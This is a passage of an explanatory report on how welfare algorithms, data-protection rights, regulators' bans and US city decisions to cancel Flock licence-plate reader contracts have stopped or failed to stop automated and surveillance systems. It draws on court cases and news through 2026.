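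On 19 November 2019, while a second claimant, Deanna Amato, was challenging her debt in court, the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. Eight days later, with the government's consent, the court declared her debt unlawful. Her lawsuit probably forced the government to act, but the court's order covered only her debt. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this use of averaging was unlawful.

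### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

Arkansas and Idaho used algorithms to allocate care, not to look for fraud. Until January 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of help disabled people on Medicaid needed at home. After that, the nurses entered answers to a long questionnaire, and a formula sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the change cut care for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. During litigation over the system, lawyers discovered that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy and diabetes.

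Legal Aid of Arkansas challenged the formula in state court. In May 2018, a judge invalidated it because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change and a chance to comment. The grounds were narrower than those of the SyRI judgment. The state could adopt another algorithm if it followed the right procedure, and in 2019 it introduced a new assessment.

In Idaho, a formula set annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When many budgets fell in 2011, the state refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in January 2012 and obtained the formula through the courts. The group's legal director, Richard Eppink, said the state had discarded about two-thirds of its records because of errors and built the formula from the rest.

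While the lawsuit continued, a federal judge ordered Idaho to restore the budgets it had cut, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2015. In March 2016, the judge ruled that the formula violated the US Constitution because it was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily. In a settlement approved in 2017, the state agreed to develop a new method. The case took about 2,000 hours of lawyers' time and more than $40,000 in expert witness fees. Few benefit claimants could pay for that, so most can stop a formula only if a legal charity takes their case.

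### Dates and replacements

These dates give the discovery, decision and switch-off times for each system. Smart Check has no switch-off time because its pilot had already finished when the city decided to drop the model.

| System | First use | Public knowledge | Decision to stop | End of use | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | 2015, under its own law | Before first use, through the legislation | 5 February 2020 | No projects running by April 2020 | Other neighbourhood profiling, later halted |
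| Rotterdam | 2017 | April 2021 | Mid-2021 | Mid-2021 | Re-examinations without the model |
| Amsterdam | 2023 pilot | Spring 2023 | Late November 2023 | Summer 2023 | Caseworkers |
| MiDAS fraud findings | October 2013 | By April 2015 | Later in 2015 | Later in 2015 | Staff decisions |
| Robodebt | 2015 pilot | Late 2016 | 19 November 2019 | Same day, for new debts | Payroll data from employers |
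| Arkansas | January 2016 | 2016 | May 2018 | End of 2018 | New assessment |
| Idaho | 2011 | By January 2012 | March 2016 | Budgets restored earlier, under an interim order | New method required by the settlement |

The dates when the public learned about these systems are the least certain. SyRI's legal basis was public from the start, and the Dutch data protection authority had raised concerns about the plan in 2012 and 2014, according to HIIG, a German research institute. But residents could not find out how the risk model worked. In Arkansas and Idaho, people knew at once that their care had been cut, but they learned why only through lawsuits.

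### Repayment after a stop

Stopping an algorithm doesn't help people it has already harmed unless someone also reopens the old decisions. In Australia, this took longer than stopping the averaging method. In May 2020, six months after abandoning the method, the government announced that it would refund A$721 million. A class action settlement approved in 2021 added A$112 million in compensation and confirmed that the government would drop the remaining debts. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission had revealed what officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

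Michigan had refunded about $21 million by 2017, but people who had lost homes or gone bankrupt also wanted damages. The state argued that they could not sue for damages, but the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in their favour in July 2022. That October, the state agreed to pay $20 million, seven years after it had ended the automatic findings. In the Netherlands, the government promised at least €30,000 to each parent wronged in the childcare benefits scandal.

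Compensation is easier when a system creates a debt, because the agency has a record of who paid and how much. People whom SyRI selected for investigation might never have found out. The law required the state to delete the risk reports after two years, which protected people's privacy but also removed evidence they might have needed for a claim. The judges rejected the request to destroy all the data, partly because the decision depended too much on individual circumstances to be made in a collective case.

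Rotterdam's executive denied that anything needed to be put right. It told the council that a re-examination was a routine interview, that people chosen by the model were treated the same as people chosen at random, and that nobody had been wrongly labelled a fraudster. This is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse's reporting that some of the people selected had their homes searched and lost benefits over small errors. Even if every interview was fair, people still had to go through one because the model had selected them.

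The Arkansas ruling could change how the state allotted care in future but could not give people back the hours of help they had gone without since 2016. Idaho's interim order protected people better because it restored their budgets while they still needed the care.

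## Can rights under data protection law stop a whole system?

Medicaid beneficiaries in Arkansas and Idaho had to find a general legal rule that the state had broken before they could stop the formulas that cut their care. People in the European Union can also use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since May 2018 has let them see, challenge and sometimes halt how companies and public bodies use data about them. Most of these rights protect one person at a time, so stopping a system for everyone usually requires a regulator to forbid the processing or a court to rule against the whole system.

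### What each article can halt

| GDPR article | Who acts | What it can stop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (access and explanation) | The person | Nothing directly, but it provides evidence | Covers only that person's data |
| 18 and 21 (restriction and objection) | The person | Use of their own data | The organisation's reasons may outweigh theirs |
| 22 (automated decisions) | The person, a regulator or a court | Decisions made solely by software | Exceptions for contracts, consent and national law |
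| 79 (court action) | The person | Unlawful use of their data | National law decides which orders a court can make |
| 80 (representation) | A nonprofit body | Whatever the people it represents could stop, and sometimes more | Acting without their mandate requires national law |
| 58(2)(f) (ban on processing) | A regulator | The processing for everyone, temporarily or for good | The regulator has discretion |
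| 66 (urgent measures) | A national regulator, in cross-border cases | Processing in its own country | Three months |

Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects, such as the loss of a benefit, or affect someone about as seriously. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

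An organisation can't avoid these rules by having an employee approve every result without reading it. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) quotes guidance from European regulators that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". But if a caseworker actually considers each case, Article 22 usually doesn't apply, and many public bodies use their scores this way, at least officially.

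Article 21 is the closest the GDPR comes to giving an ordinary person an interim stop. People can object, based on their own situation, when an organisation justifies using their data by a public task or its own legitimate interests. The organisation must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override theirs. While it examines the objection, the person can use Article 18 to limit it to storing the data. That limit has an exception for important public interests, and a city might well argue that preventing fraud is one. If the city can show that a law obliges it to do the scoring, the person has no right to object.

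Going to court under Article 79 may not stop future processing either. In a September 2025 case against the German bank Quirin, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the GDPR does not itself give people a right to a court order against future unlawful processing if they aren't asking for their data to be erased. Member states may allow such orders under their own law.

A regulator's ban under Article 58(2)(f) is the most direct way to stop a whole system. For companies that operate across Europe, the regulator in the country of their main European office normally takes the lead, but Article 66 lets others act alone in an emergency. The regulator in Norway, which also applies the GDPR, did this in July 2023 when it temporarily banned Meta from using people's behaviour to target advertisements without their consent. That October, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB),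 which coordinates national regulators, decided to extend the ban across the European Economic Area. A regulator would not need this procedure to ban a city's fraud score, because a public body answers to its own country's regulator.

### How two rulings on credit scores widened these rights

The first ruling began with a German woman who could not get a loan because of information from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. If that was right, she could not get an explanation from anyone, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA had not made the decision.

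The CJEU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low.

The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. This reading could matter more for stopping a whole system than the point about scores, because a regulator can act against unlawful automated decisions without waiting for each person to object. The barristers' chambers Cloisters advised lawyers in every field to know the judgment, since automated decisions now extend to local government (*CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*).

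In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested the opposite. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result.

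A company doesn't satisfy this right by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because most people could not understand either. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how much different data about her would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. Under this rule, Idaho's health department could not have refused to explain its formula simply by calling it a trade secret.

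Both women waited years. The German woman complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. The Austrian customer won a binding decision from a national court in October 2019, but the city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce it because they considered that the company had explained enough, although it had told her nothing more since the decision. The CJEU ruled more than five years after that decision. Later cases may go faster now that the law is clearer. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

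### A resident with a high fraud score

Suppose a city gives each of its 20,000 welfare recipients a fraud score and investigates the 1,000 with the highest scores. One of those 1,000 gets a letter asking for her bank statements. She has never broken the rules and wants to know why the city chose her.

She first asks for her data under Article 15. The city has a month to answer, or three if the request is complicated. It should send her the data it holds on her, including the score. It may refuse to explain the score, arguing that a caseworker makes the decisions. She can reply that the caseworkers investigate everyone in the top 1,000, so the score is itself the decision, as it was in the SCHUFA case.

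She also objects under Article 21 and asks the city to leave her data out of the scoring while it considers her objection. If the city cannot show that its reasons override hers, she stays out of the ranking. If software has already cut her benefit without a caseworker's involvement, she can demand that a person review the decision, though that person may reach the same one.

Suppose a city scores 20,000 people and has the staff to investigate the 1,000 ranked highest. Even if one of them objects and wins on every point, the city investigates the person ranked 1,001st instead. If 200 of them object successfully, the city investigates the next 200 and goes on scoring the other 19,800.

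To stop the score for everyone, she can complain to the national regulator, which can ban the scoring and must tell her about its progress within three months. But she can't insist on a ban, because the CJEU held in September 2024 that a regulator need not use its corrective powers every time it finds a breach. She can ask a court to review the regulator's decision, and the CJEU confirmed in its SCHUFA judgment that this review must be a full one.

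The regulator would also have to decide two legal questions that the CJEU's rulings on credit leave open. One is whether an investigation affects the person investigated seriously enough to count under Article 22. The Hague District Court thought that a SyRI risk report significantly affected a person's private life, but did not decide whether producing one was an automated decision under the GDPR. The other is whether national law authorises the score. The GDPR's preamble gives monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as an example of what a law may authorise. If parliament has passed such a law with proper safeguards, the regulator may have no grounds for a ban. An organisation would then have to challenge the law itself, as the claimants did with SyRI, or persuade the city to give up the score.

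### How quickly do regulators act, and do their bans last?

A data protection regulator can stop a system quickly. On 30 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Italy's regulator, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante said OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy within about a day.

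The ban was provisional, and the Garante soon published conditions for lifting it. OpenAI added privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. ChatGPT was back on 28 April, about four weeks after the order. The Garante continued its investigation and in December 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company said it would appeal. The order changed how OpenAI ran ChatGPT in Italy but did not keep it out permanently.

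OpenAI had no European office in March 2023, so the Garante could act without consulting other regulators. It has since established itself in Ireland, so a similar Italian ban would now probably need the urgent procedure, with its three-month limit. The Garante has continued to act quickly against companies without a European base. In January 2025, it banned the Chinese company DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data, two days after asking how its chatbot used that data. DeepSeek had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In October 2025, the Garante issued a similar order against Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude images of real people.

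A ban's effect depends on whether the regulator can enforce it, as the decisions on Clearview AI show. In February 2022, Italy banned the facial recognition company from collecting images of people in Italy, ordered it to delete those it had and fined it €20 million. Greece and France issued similar orders that year. In 2023, France fined Clearview a further €5.2 million because it had sent no proof that it had complied. The Dutch regulator fined the company €30.5 million in September 2024. The regulator said that the earlier fines did not seem to have changed Clearview's behaviour and that it was looking into whether it could hold the directors personally liable.

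Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that the GDPR applies to it. In Britain, a tribunal cancelled the company's £7.5 million fine in 2023, ruling that the regulator lacked jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. Regulators have had more success with local users of the software, such as police forces, which cannot ignore their own country's regulator as a company in New York can. Sweden's regulator fined the police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using Clearview and ordered better training.

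Local organisations can still be hard to stop if they have no alternative to the system they use. In July 2022, after a case that began with a father's complaint about his son's Google account, Denmark's regulator banned the municipality of Helsingør from using Google's software in its schools. Teachers and pupils depended on the software, so the regulator suspended the ban eight weeks later to let the municipality keep using it while fixing the problems. In February 2024, by contrast, when Britain's regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop scanning employees' faces and fingerprints to record attendance, it could point out that ID cards or key fobs would do the same job.

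Regulators often fine an organisation long after the harm. In August 2026, the Dutch regulator imposed the largest penalty for automated decisions, fining Uber €825 million for using software to suspend or permanently deactivate drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reported that the case followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered Uber's practices between 2018 and 2022. A driver locked out in 2018 had therefore waited eight years for the fine. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* records that the fine was for breaches of Article 22 and of the duty to inform people. Uber has appealed, and its appeals against three earlier Dutch fines are also unresolved, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated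 driver blocking* (2026). The fine may well deter other companies from letting software dismiss people, but it does not restore the drivers' accounts.

### Police use and the Bridges case

When police process personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, the EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 applies instead of the GDPR. The directive restricts solely automated decisions and lets member states give regulators the power to ban processing, but it has no equivalent of the GDPR's right to object. Someone on a police watch list therefore cannot demand that the force pause its use of their data while it considers their objection.

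The leading British case on police facial recognition involved both human rights law and the UK rules implementing this directive. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, sued South Wales Police over live cameras that had probably scanned his face in the city centre in December 2017 and at a protest in March 2018. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won on three points in the Court of Appeal in August 2020.

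The judges found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watch list and where to use the cameras. This also made the force's assessment of the risks to people's data inadequate. They also found that the force had not taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court rejected Bridges' argument that the scanning was disproportionate. It declared the past use unlawful but did not forbid the force to use facial recognition again.

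South Wales Police stopped its live scanning and said it could work with the judgment. It resumed after the College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, published national guidance in 2022. Like Arkansas after the home care ruling, the force was free to start again once it had corrected its procedure. Bridges's case helped other people, because police now have to follow clearer rules about whom they look for and where, but it did not give him the right to walk through Cardiff without having his face scanned.

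### The law in late 2026

Britain has weakened its version of Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to make significant decisions about people by software alone, unless the decisions use especially sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. A British resident can therefore still challenge her own result, but a regulator can no longer presume that the whole system is forbidden unless an exception applies.

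The European Commission proposed a similar change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments seem not to have supported the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that it had apparently disappeared from a compromise text that the Council of the EU, which represents those governments, was discussing early that year.

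The Council agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) describes changes on AI training, sensitive data and cookies, but mentions none to Article 22. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), and the two can negotiate only after that. Until they agree, the existing Article 22 and the CJEU's reading of it continue to apply.

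The Council's position would also let people object to any use of their data by an AI system, whatever legal basis the organisation relied on, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). A city could then no longer defeat an objection from the resident with the fraud score just by showing that a law obliged it to score her. But the Council wants to make it easier to refuse access requests that are unfounded or excessive. This could harm her more than the broader right to object would help her, since she needs to see her data to know what to object to.

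Some rules in the EU's AI Act, by contrast, forbid a whole kind of system without anyone having to complain. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned certain uses of AI, even in systems already in operation. It forbids building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet, which is how Clearview built its own. It also forbids using only a person's profile or personality to predict that they will commit a crime. Police may use live facial recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime, and only if national law allows it.

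Article 5 also bans some kinds of social scoring, which could include a badly designed fraud score. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines give the example of a welfare agency that estimates the risk of fraud from unrelated facts, such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse. A score based on undeclared income would probably be lawful.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects them. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even if a person makes the final decision, so a city could not avoid it by arguing that its caseworkers decide. Amendments in force since July 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk systems in areas such as welfare until December 2027, but did not postpone Article 86 itself. It's unclear how useful the article is until then, because it depends on the definition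 of a high-risk system.

### Can individual rights deal with collective harm?

Critics argue that rights people exercise individually cannot deal with harm to a group. If one resident objects, for example, someone else is investigated instead. Discrimination is also hard to see from a single case. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, points out that people often cannot tell whether an opaque system has discriminated against them. Journalists needed Rotterdam's model and data on thousands of people to show that the model gave women higher scores. A woman could not have discovered this from an explanation of her own score.

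Zuiderveen Borgesius also warns that AI can sort people into new groups that do not match any characteristic protected by discrimination law, such as race or sex. Members of such a group may not know it exists, which makes it hard for them to organise. He recommends better enforcement and separate rules for different sectors, since a credit score and a police forecast raise different problems.

Defenders of data protection law can reply that organisations may act for many people at once. In 2022, the CJEU let a German consumer federation sue Meta without a mandate from any user and without identifying anyone whose data the company had misused. More than 170 French Uber drivers complained to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, which passed their complaints to the French regulator. Those complaints led to several fines from the Dutch regulator. The SyRI claimants stopped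 the system for everyone, though they relied mainly on human rights law.

Collective legal action is a stronger option against companies than against cities. The EU's Representative Actions Directive requires every member state to let approved organisations sue businesses on behalf of consumers, including over breaches of the GDPR. But a welfare recipient is not the city's customer, so the directive is unlikely to help her. An organisation can act for her only if her country lets it do so without a mandate from the people affected, under Article 80 of the GDPR, or has another form of collective action, as the Netherlands does. Even then, the organisation has to find the money and decide that the case against her city is worth bringing.

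Representative actions also leave one part of the criticism unanswered, because judges and regulators decide whether a system is lawful, not whether the people living with it want it. If a city's score has a proper legal basis, works as described and comes with good explanations, a regulator has little reason to ban it, even if most residents would vote to switch it off. Residents would have to persuade their elected council to end its use.

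## What happened when cities cancelled licence-plate reader contracts in 2026?

In 2026, residents of many US cities persuaded their councils to stop using licence-plate readers. Their main target was Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that supplies the readers to police forces across the country. By late August, about three cities or counties a day were ending or suspending contracts with the company. San Diego shut off its readers in November and appears to be the largest city so far to do so.

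Unlike many early facial recognition bans, these votes took away a tool that police used every day. But the cameras sometimes kept recording after a vote, because Flock owned them and some cities had no way to switch them off.

### How the network works

Flock's software logs each vehicle's make, model and colour as well as its number plate (Michigan Public, 2026). An officer can therefore search for a red pickup truck without knowing its number. The company runs a national network of this data, so police can follow a vehicle far outside their own city.

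Flock told the Washington Post in August 2026 that it had more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities and logged about 20 billion scans a month, according to Young Americans for Liberty, a group that campaigns against the cameras. That is roughly 5,500 scans per camera per day, and nearly all must be of drivers nobody is looking for.

Flock says each city controls who can see its data, but cities sometimes shared far more than they meant to. In Oxford, Ohio, 2,215 police departments could see the city's records, according to WYSU's *Oxford terminates Flock contract while other Butler County residents protest* (2026). Police in Syracuse "inadvertently" opened their database to Flock's whole network of more than 5,000 clients. Central Current reported that 175 searches related to US Customs and Border Protection then included Syracuse data.

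Police departments rent the system from Flock, which installs and owns the cameras and gives officers access to the software (Feder, 2026, *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*). Many councils gave these contracts little thought. EFF describes suppliers hiding contracts in consent agendas, the lists of routine items that a council approves in one vote, and using shared purchasing agreements to avoid competitive bidding.

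### Why did councils turn against Flock?

Immigration enforcement was the most common complaint in Democratic-leaning cities. Santa Cruz, California, voted 6 to 1 on 13 January to end its contract after reports that outside agencies had searched its data for federal authorities, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to Santa Cruz Local (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in March that Flock had told the city it had turned off national searches for California agencies and added filters to block searches that mentioned immigration. An officer could probably get around such filters by typing a different reason for the search.

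Councillors in Cambridge, Massachusetts, were also worried because police elsewhere had used the network to look for a woman who had given herself an abortion, according to The Record's *Flock cameras remained active in two cities*.

Officers also misused the system for their own purposes, and the software made mistakes. Smalley (2026) reported in *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* that a police officer in Lufkin, Texas, faced 100 felony charges for misusing Flock data. An inspector general in Los Angeles alleged that police had investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock wrongly flagged their cars as stolen. Feder, a motoring journalist, wrote that police in Plymouth, Minnesota, tracked his car for days before four officers wrongly stopped him and his wife. His city council cancelled its contract three months later.

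Better settings could have fixed some of these problems, but councils no longer trusted the people using the system. A police review commission in Oxford recommended keeping the cameras and sharing data only with neighbouring counties. Council member Snavely, who proposed ending the contract, said that even this limited sharing meant "letting go of a lot of data". Oxford could supervise its own officers, but it would have had to rely on neighbouring departments' own accounts of how their officers behaved.

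Republicans objected too. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said that where people drove was "none of the government's damn business", and on 31 August the state's transport department barred plate readers from state highways. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras, and El Paso and several smaller places then ended their contracts. Two Arizona cities, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, ended their contracts on the same day (Gioino, 2026, *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*).

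### San Diego's second camera dispute

San Diego had switched off one camera network before it approved Flock's, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a republished San Diego Union-Tribune article. About a decade ago, the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlight cameras to collect data on traffic and parking. It took the police more than a year to realise that about 3,000 streetlights contained cameras. In 2018 they began using the footage to solve crimes, including a fatal shooting at a restaurant. Privacy and civil rights groups formed a coalition against the cameras, and by late summer 2020 the whole network had been switched off.

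The coalition, TRUST SD, also won a surveillance ordinance. EFF reported that the council later removed many of the ordinance's transparency provisions. But the council kept the annual review of each technology, and that review eventually ended the use of Flock.

San Diego's council approved streetlight cameras and plate readers at 500 locations on 1 August 2023 (City of San Diego, 2023). Final approval came that November, with a five-year agreement (City of San Diego, *Crime-Solving Cameras First to Receive Authorization Under Surveillance Ordinance*, 2023). Ubicquia, the main contractor, supplied the cameras, and Flock was its subcontractor. Mayor Todd Gloria said the technology would help bring killers to justice.

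Two years later, San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board said in its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), dated 5 November, that Flock and the police were not complying with the ordinance. It recommended an interim stop until the police had corrected their annual report. Police chief Scott Wahl admitted to the council that there had been unauthorised access to the data but called it "an honest miss", KPBS (2025) reported. Hundreds of people attended the December review, and most of those who spoke opposed the readers, but the council voted 5 to 3 to keep them, according to 10News.

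Some council leaders who were willing to accept plate readers still had doubts about the supplier. In December, LaCava and Lee (2025), in *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia*, asked the police to look for other companies, citing changes in federal policy and community concern about Flock in particular. The same month, the police quietly signed a contract for another Flock product, Nova, without taking it through the review process. They said it was exempt, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which revealed the deal in April.

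Flock's opponents on the council next tried to cut its $2 million-a-year contract from the budget. In June 2026, four members voted for the cut, one short of the five needed, Voice of San Diego reported. The opponents gained a fifth vote on 13 October, when Stephen Whitburn, who had supported the readers in 2025, changed his mind (McWhinney, 2026, *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*). Eight days later, the council's budget committee voted unanimously to cancel the contract (McWhinney, 2026, *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract*).

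The mayor could still have vetoed the decision at that point. Then the public learned that police had used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reported that the department's internal affairs unit had used the readers in six misconduct investigations. The department said its rules allowed this. If the rules do let police track a domestic violence victim, that is arguably more worrying than one officer breaking them.

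Two more council members, Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert, withdrew their support, giving opponents enough votes to override a veto. Council president Joe LaCava brought the annual review forward from December, and on 13 November the mayor promised not to use his veto. Three days later, the council voted 7 to 0, with two members absent, to withdraw the police's authority to use plate readers. It also voted 5 to 2 to withdraw authority for the streetlight cameras, but let the police keep dozens of other technologies.

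By noon the next day, every officer had lost access except two administrators who were closing the system down. Flock confirmed on 20 November that it had "deactivated and disconnected" its services. The city is working with Flock to erase the data, except footage police had already saved as evidence, and Ubicquia has agreed to remove the cameras. The binding vote came just over a year after the privacy board's advice, but the shutdown was confirmed within four days of the vote.

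### Did the readers solve crimes?

San Diego's police said that from 2024 to December 2025 the readers had helped in more than 600 investigations and led to more than 420 arrests. Police had also recovered at least 20 guns and 440 stolen vehicles, and valued the stolen property at $5.8 million. Car theft fell by 20 per cent in the first year of use. At about $2 million a year, the contract looks like good value.

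The figures don't show how much of this the police would have achieved without the readers. Police sometimes find stolen cars by ordinary means, and an investigation that the readers "assisted" might have succeeded anyway. The 20 per cent fall compares 2023 with 2024 in one city, so it could include the effect of anything else that reduced car theft in 2024. Arrests are also a weak measure, since some of the people arrested may have been innocent.

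A better study would compare similar neighbourhoods with and without readers, or neighbourhoods that got them at different times. San Diego could now run a rough test of the effect of removing them. If the readers were preventing many thefts, car theft there should rise in 2027 compared with nearby cities that kept theirs.

Individual cases are better evidence that the cameras can help. Michigan Public reported that police credited the cameras with finding the body of the suspect in the Brown University shooting at a storage facility in New Hampshire. In San Jose, California, the police chief listed crimes that officers had solved with the readers, and the council kept all 500 readers. The council cut how long police could store the data from a year to 30 days, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions*. That would limit how far back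 an officer could trace someone's movements but wouldn't prevent misuse of recent data.

Chris Skinner, the police chief in Eugene, Oregon, still supported plate readers after his department ended its Flock contract. He said the problem was the vendor. A trustworthy supplier would resolve his objection, but not the objections of people who don't want the police to log every car.

### How many places cancelled?

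Secure Justice, which also took action against San Francisco's police, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026), published on 30 August. About 165 of them did so in 2026, including 90 in August, four times as many as in July.

Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* counts suspensions and decisions not to renew as well as cancellations, and it dates each entry by the vote or announcement rather than when the cameras stopped. Campaigners and volunteers compile it, though anyone can check its sources. San Diego's vote and others since August would add to the total.

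Flock told reporters that more than 5,000 communities used its products, so 214 departures over five years equal about 4 per cent of that total. The company also said that in 2026 it had gained about ten new city customers for every one that did not renew, but it wouldn't say how many. If it was counting all 165 departures, it would have needed about 1,650 new cities in eight months, a third of its stated customer base. It was probably counting fewer losses, perhaps leaving out cities that cancelled before their contracts expired.

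Neither figure gives the proportion of councils that kept Flock when they had to decide, because Flock did not say how many existing customers had renewed. The cancellations were a serious political defeat for the company, but its business had not yet collapsed. Brian Hofer, who runs Secure Justice, expects the cancellations to weaken the network too, because each one leaves the remaining customers with fewer cameras to search.

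### One supplier or the whole technology?

Most of these votes ended a contract with one company. Denver dropped Flock and awarded a plate-reader contract to its rival Axon in March 2026, according to the website breached.company (2026). Syracuse also switched to Axon, and Santa Cruz did not rule out another supplier. Changing suppliers may let fewer outside agencies see a driver's data, but local police still log the car.

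Tempe, Arizona, shut off all 33 of its licence-plate readers on 26 August and said it would not hire another company to replace them (Centers, 2026, *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*). San Diego's council withdrew permission for the technology itself, so the police would need the council's approval to use another company's readers. It's less clear what happens to Nova, which the police had never submitted for approval.

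A wider ordinance, like those in Urbana and Pflugerville, can require a public decision before the police adopt a new system, so that they can't quietly replace the old one. It doesn't have to ban plate readers permanently.

The Los Angeles police department announced in July that it would not renew its contract for 138 Flock cameras because it objected to the company's terms on who owned the data. Less than a week later, it was renegotiating, Fortune (2026) reported. The two sides had not reached a deal by early September. The decision belonged to the police, so they could also reverse it. The city's civilian Police Commission has since required public input and its own vote before the department signs any new contract for plate readers.

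### Why did some cameras keep recording?

In October 2025, Eugene told Flock to turn off the city's 57 cameras. In early December, resident Ky Fireside checked an online portal and found that the system was still collecting data, with nearly 8,500 vehicles recorded in the previous 30 days. At least one camera had stayed on, and Fireside said the city had no control over when the cameras ran. Police terminated the contract on 5 December, two days after Fireside alerted officials.

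In Cambridge, the council had ordered 16 cameras off while it considered the risks, but in late November Flock's technicians installed two more. The city said the technicians were following an old work order that should have been cancelled. The error may well have been innocent, but the city ended the contract over the breach of trust. A Flock lobbyist told the council that the company had removed both cameras and that nobody had accessed any data.

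Verona, Wisconsin, needed weeks to get rid of just three cameras. 404 Media's *Flock ‘Objects to Our Removing Their Equipment’* describes emails in which Flock told the city not to take the cameras down and a Flock employee was unsure whether the company could disable them remotely. City staff covered them with black plastic bags, as did officials in Dayton, Ohio, and Evanston, Illinois.

In Plymouth, the council voted on 22 September 2026 and the police suspended their accounts the next morning. Local officers could no longer search, but the cameras may have kept recording. After more than a week without a reply from Flock's head office, the police chief had his staff unplug the cameras. They were still on their poles a month after the vote. According to Central Current, Syracuse told Flock in March and again in April that it had to comply with the city's decision, then unplugged the readers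 itself when the company did nothing.

These cases don't prove that Flock deliberately ignored cities. Flagscanner's *City of Flagstaff provides update on removal of Flock safety cameras* reported that the company's cameras in Flagstaff, Arizona, were switched off immediately after the council's vote in December 2025, and only their removal had to wait for a permit. San Diego had a confirmed shutdown within four days. But residents can't tell from the street whether a camera is recording, and even city officials may have to rely on the company's word.

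### What contract terms do to speed

A council can cancel a contract early or wait for it to expire. Waiting avoids a dispute over breaking the contract, but the cameras keep running in the meantime. Flock blamed the confusion in Verona on this difference, saying the city had voted not to renew rather than to cancel mid-term. But the mayor said the cameras were still working after the contract had ended, so Flock's explanation doesn't account for the whole delay.

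The city council in El Cerrito, California, voted in May not to renew its contract with Flock, which ended in early June. More than 70 days later, 23 cameras, about half the total, were still up, according to KTVU's *El Cerrito residents demand removal of Flock surveillance cameras past deadline*. Flock sent the city work orders for their removal, but staff couldn't open them because the city no longer had an account. Some residents taped over or spray-painted the lenses, and officials considered fining the company.

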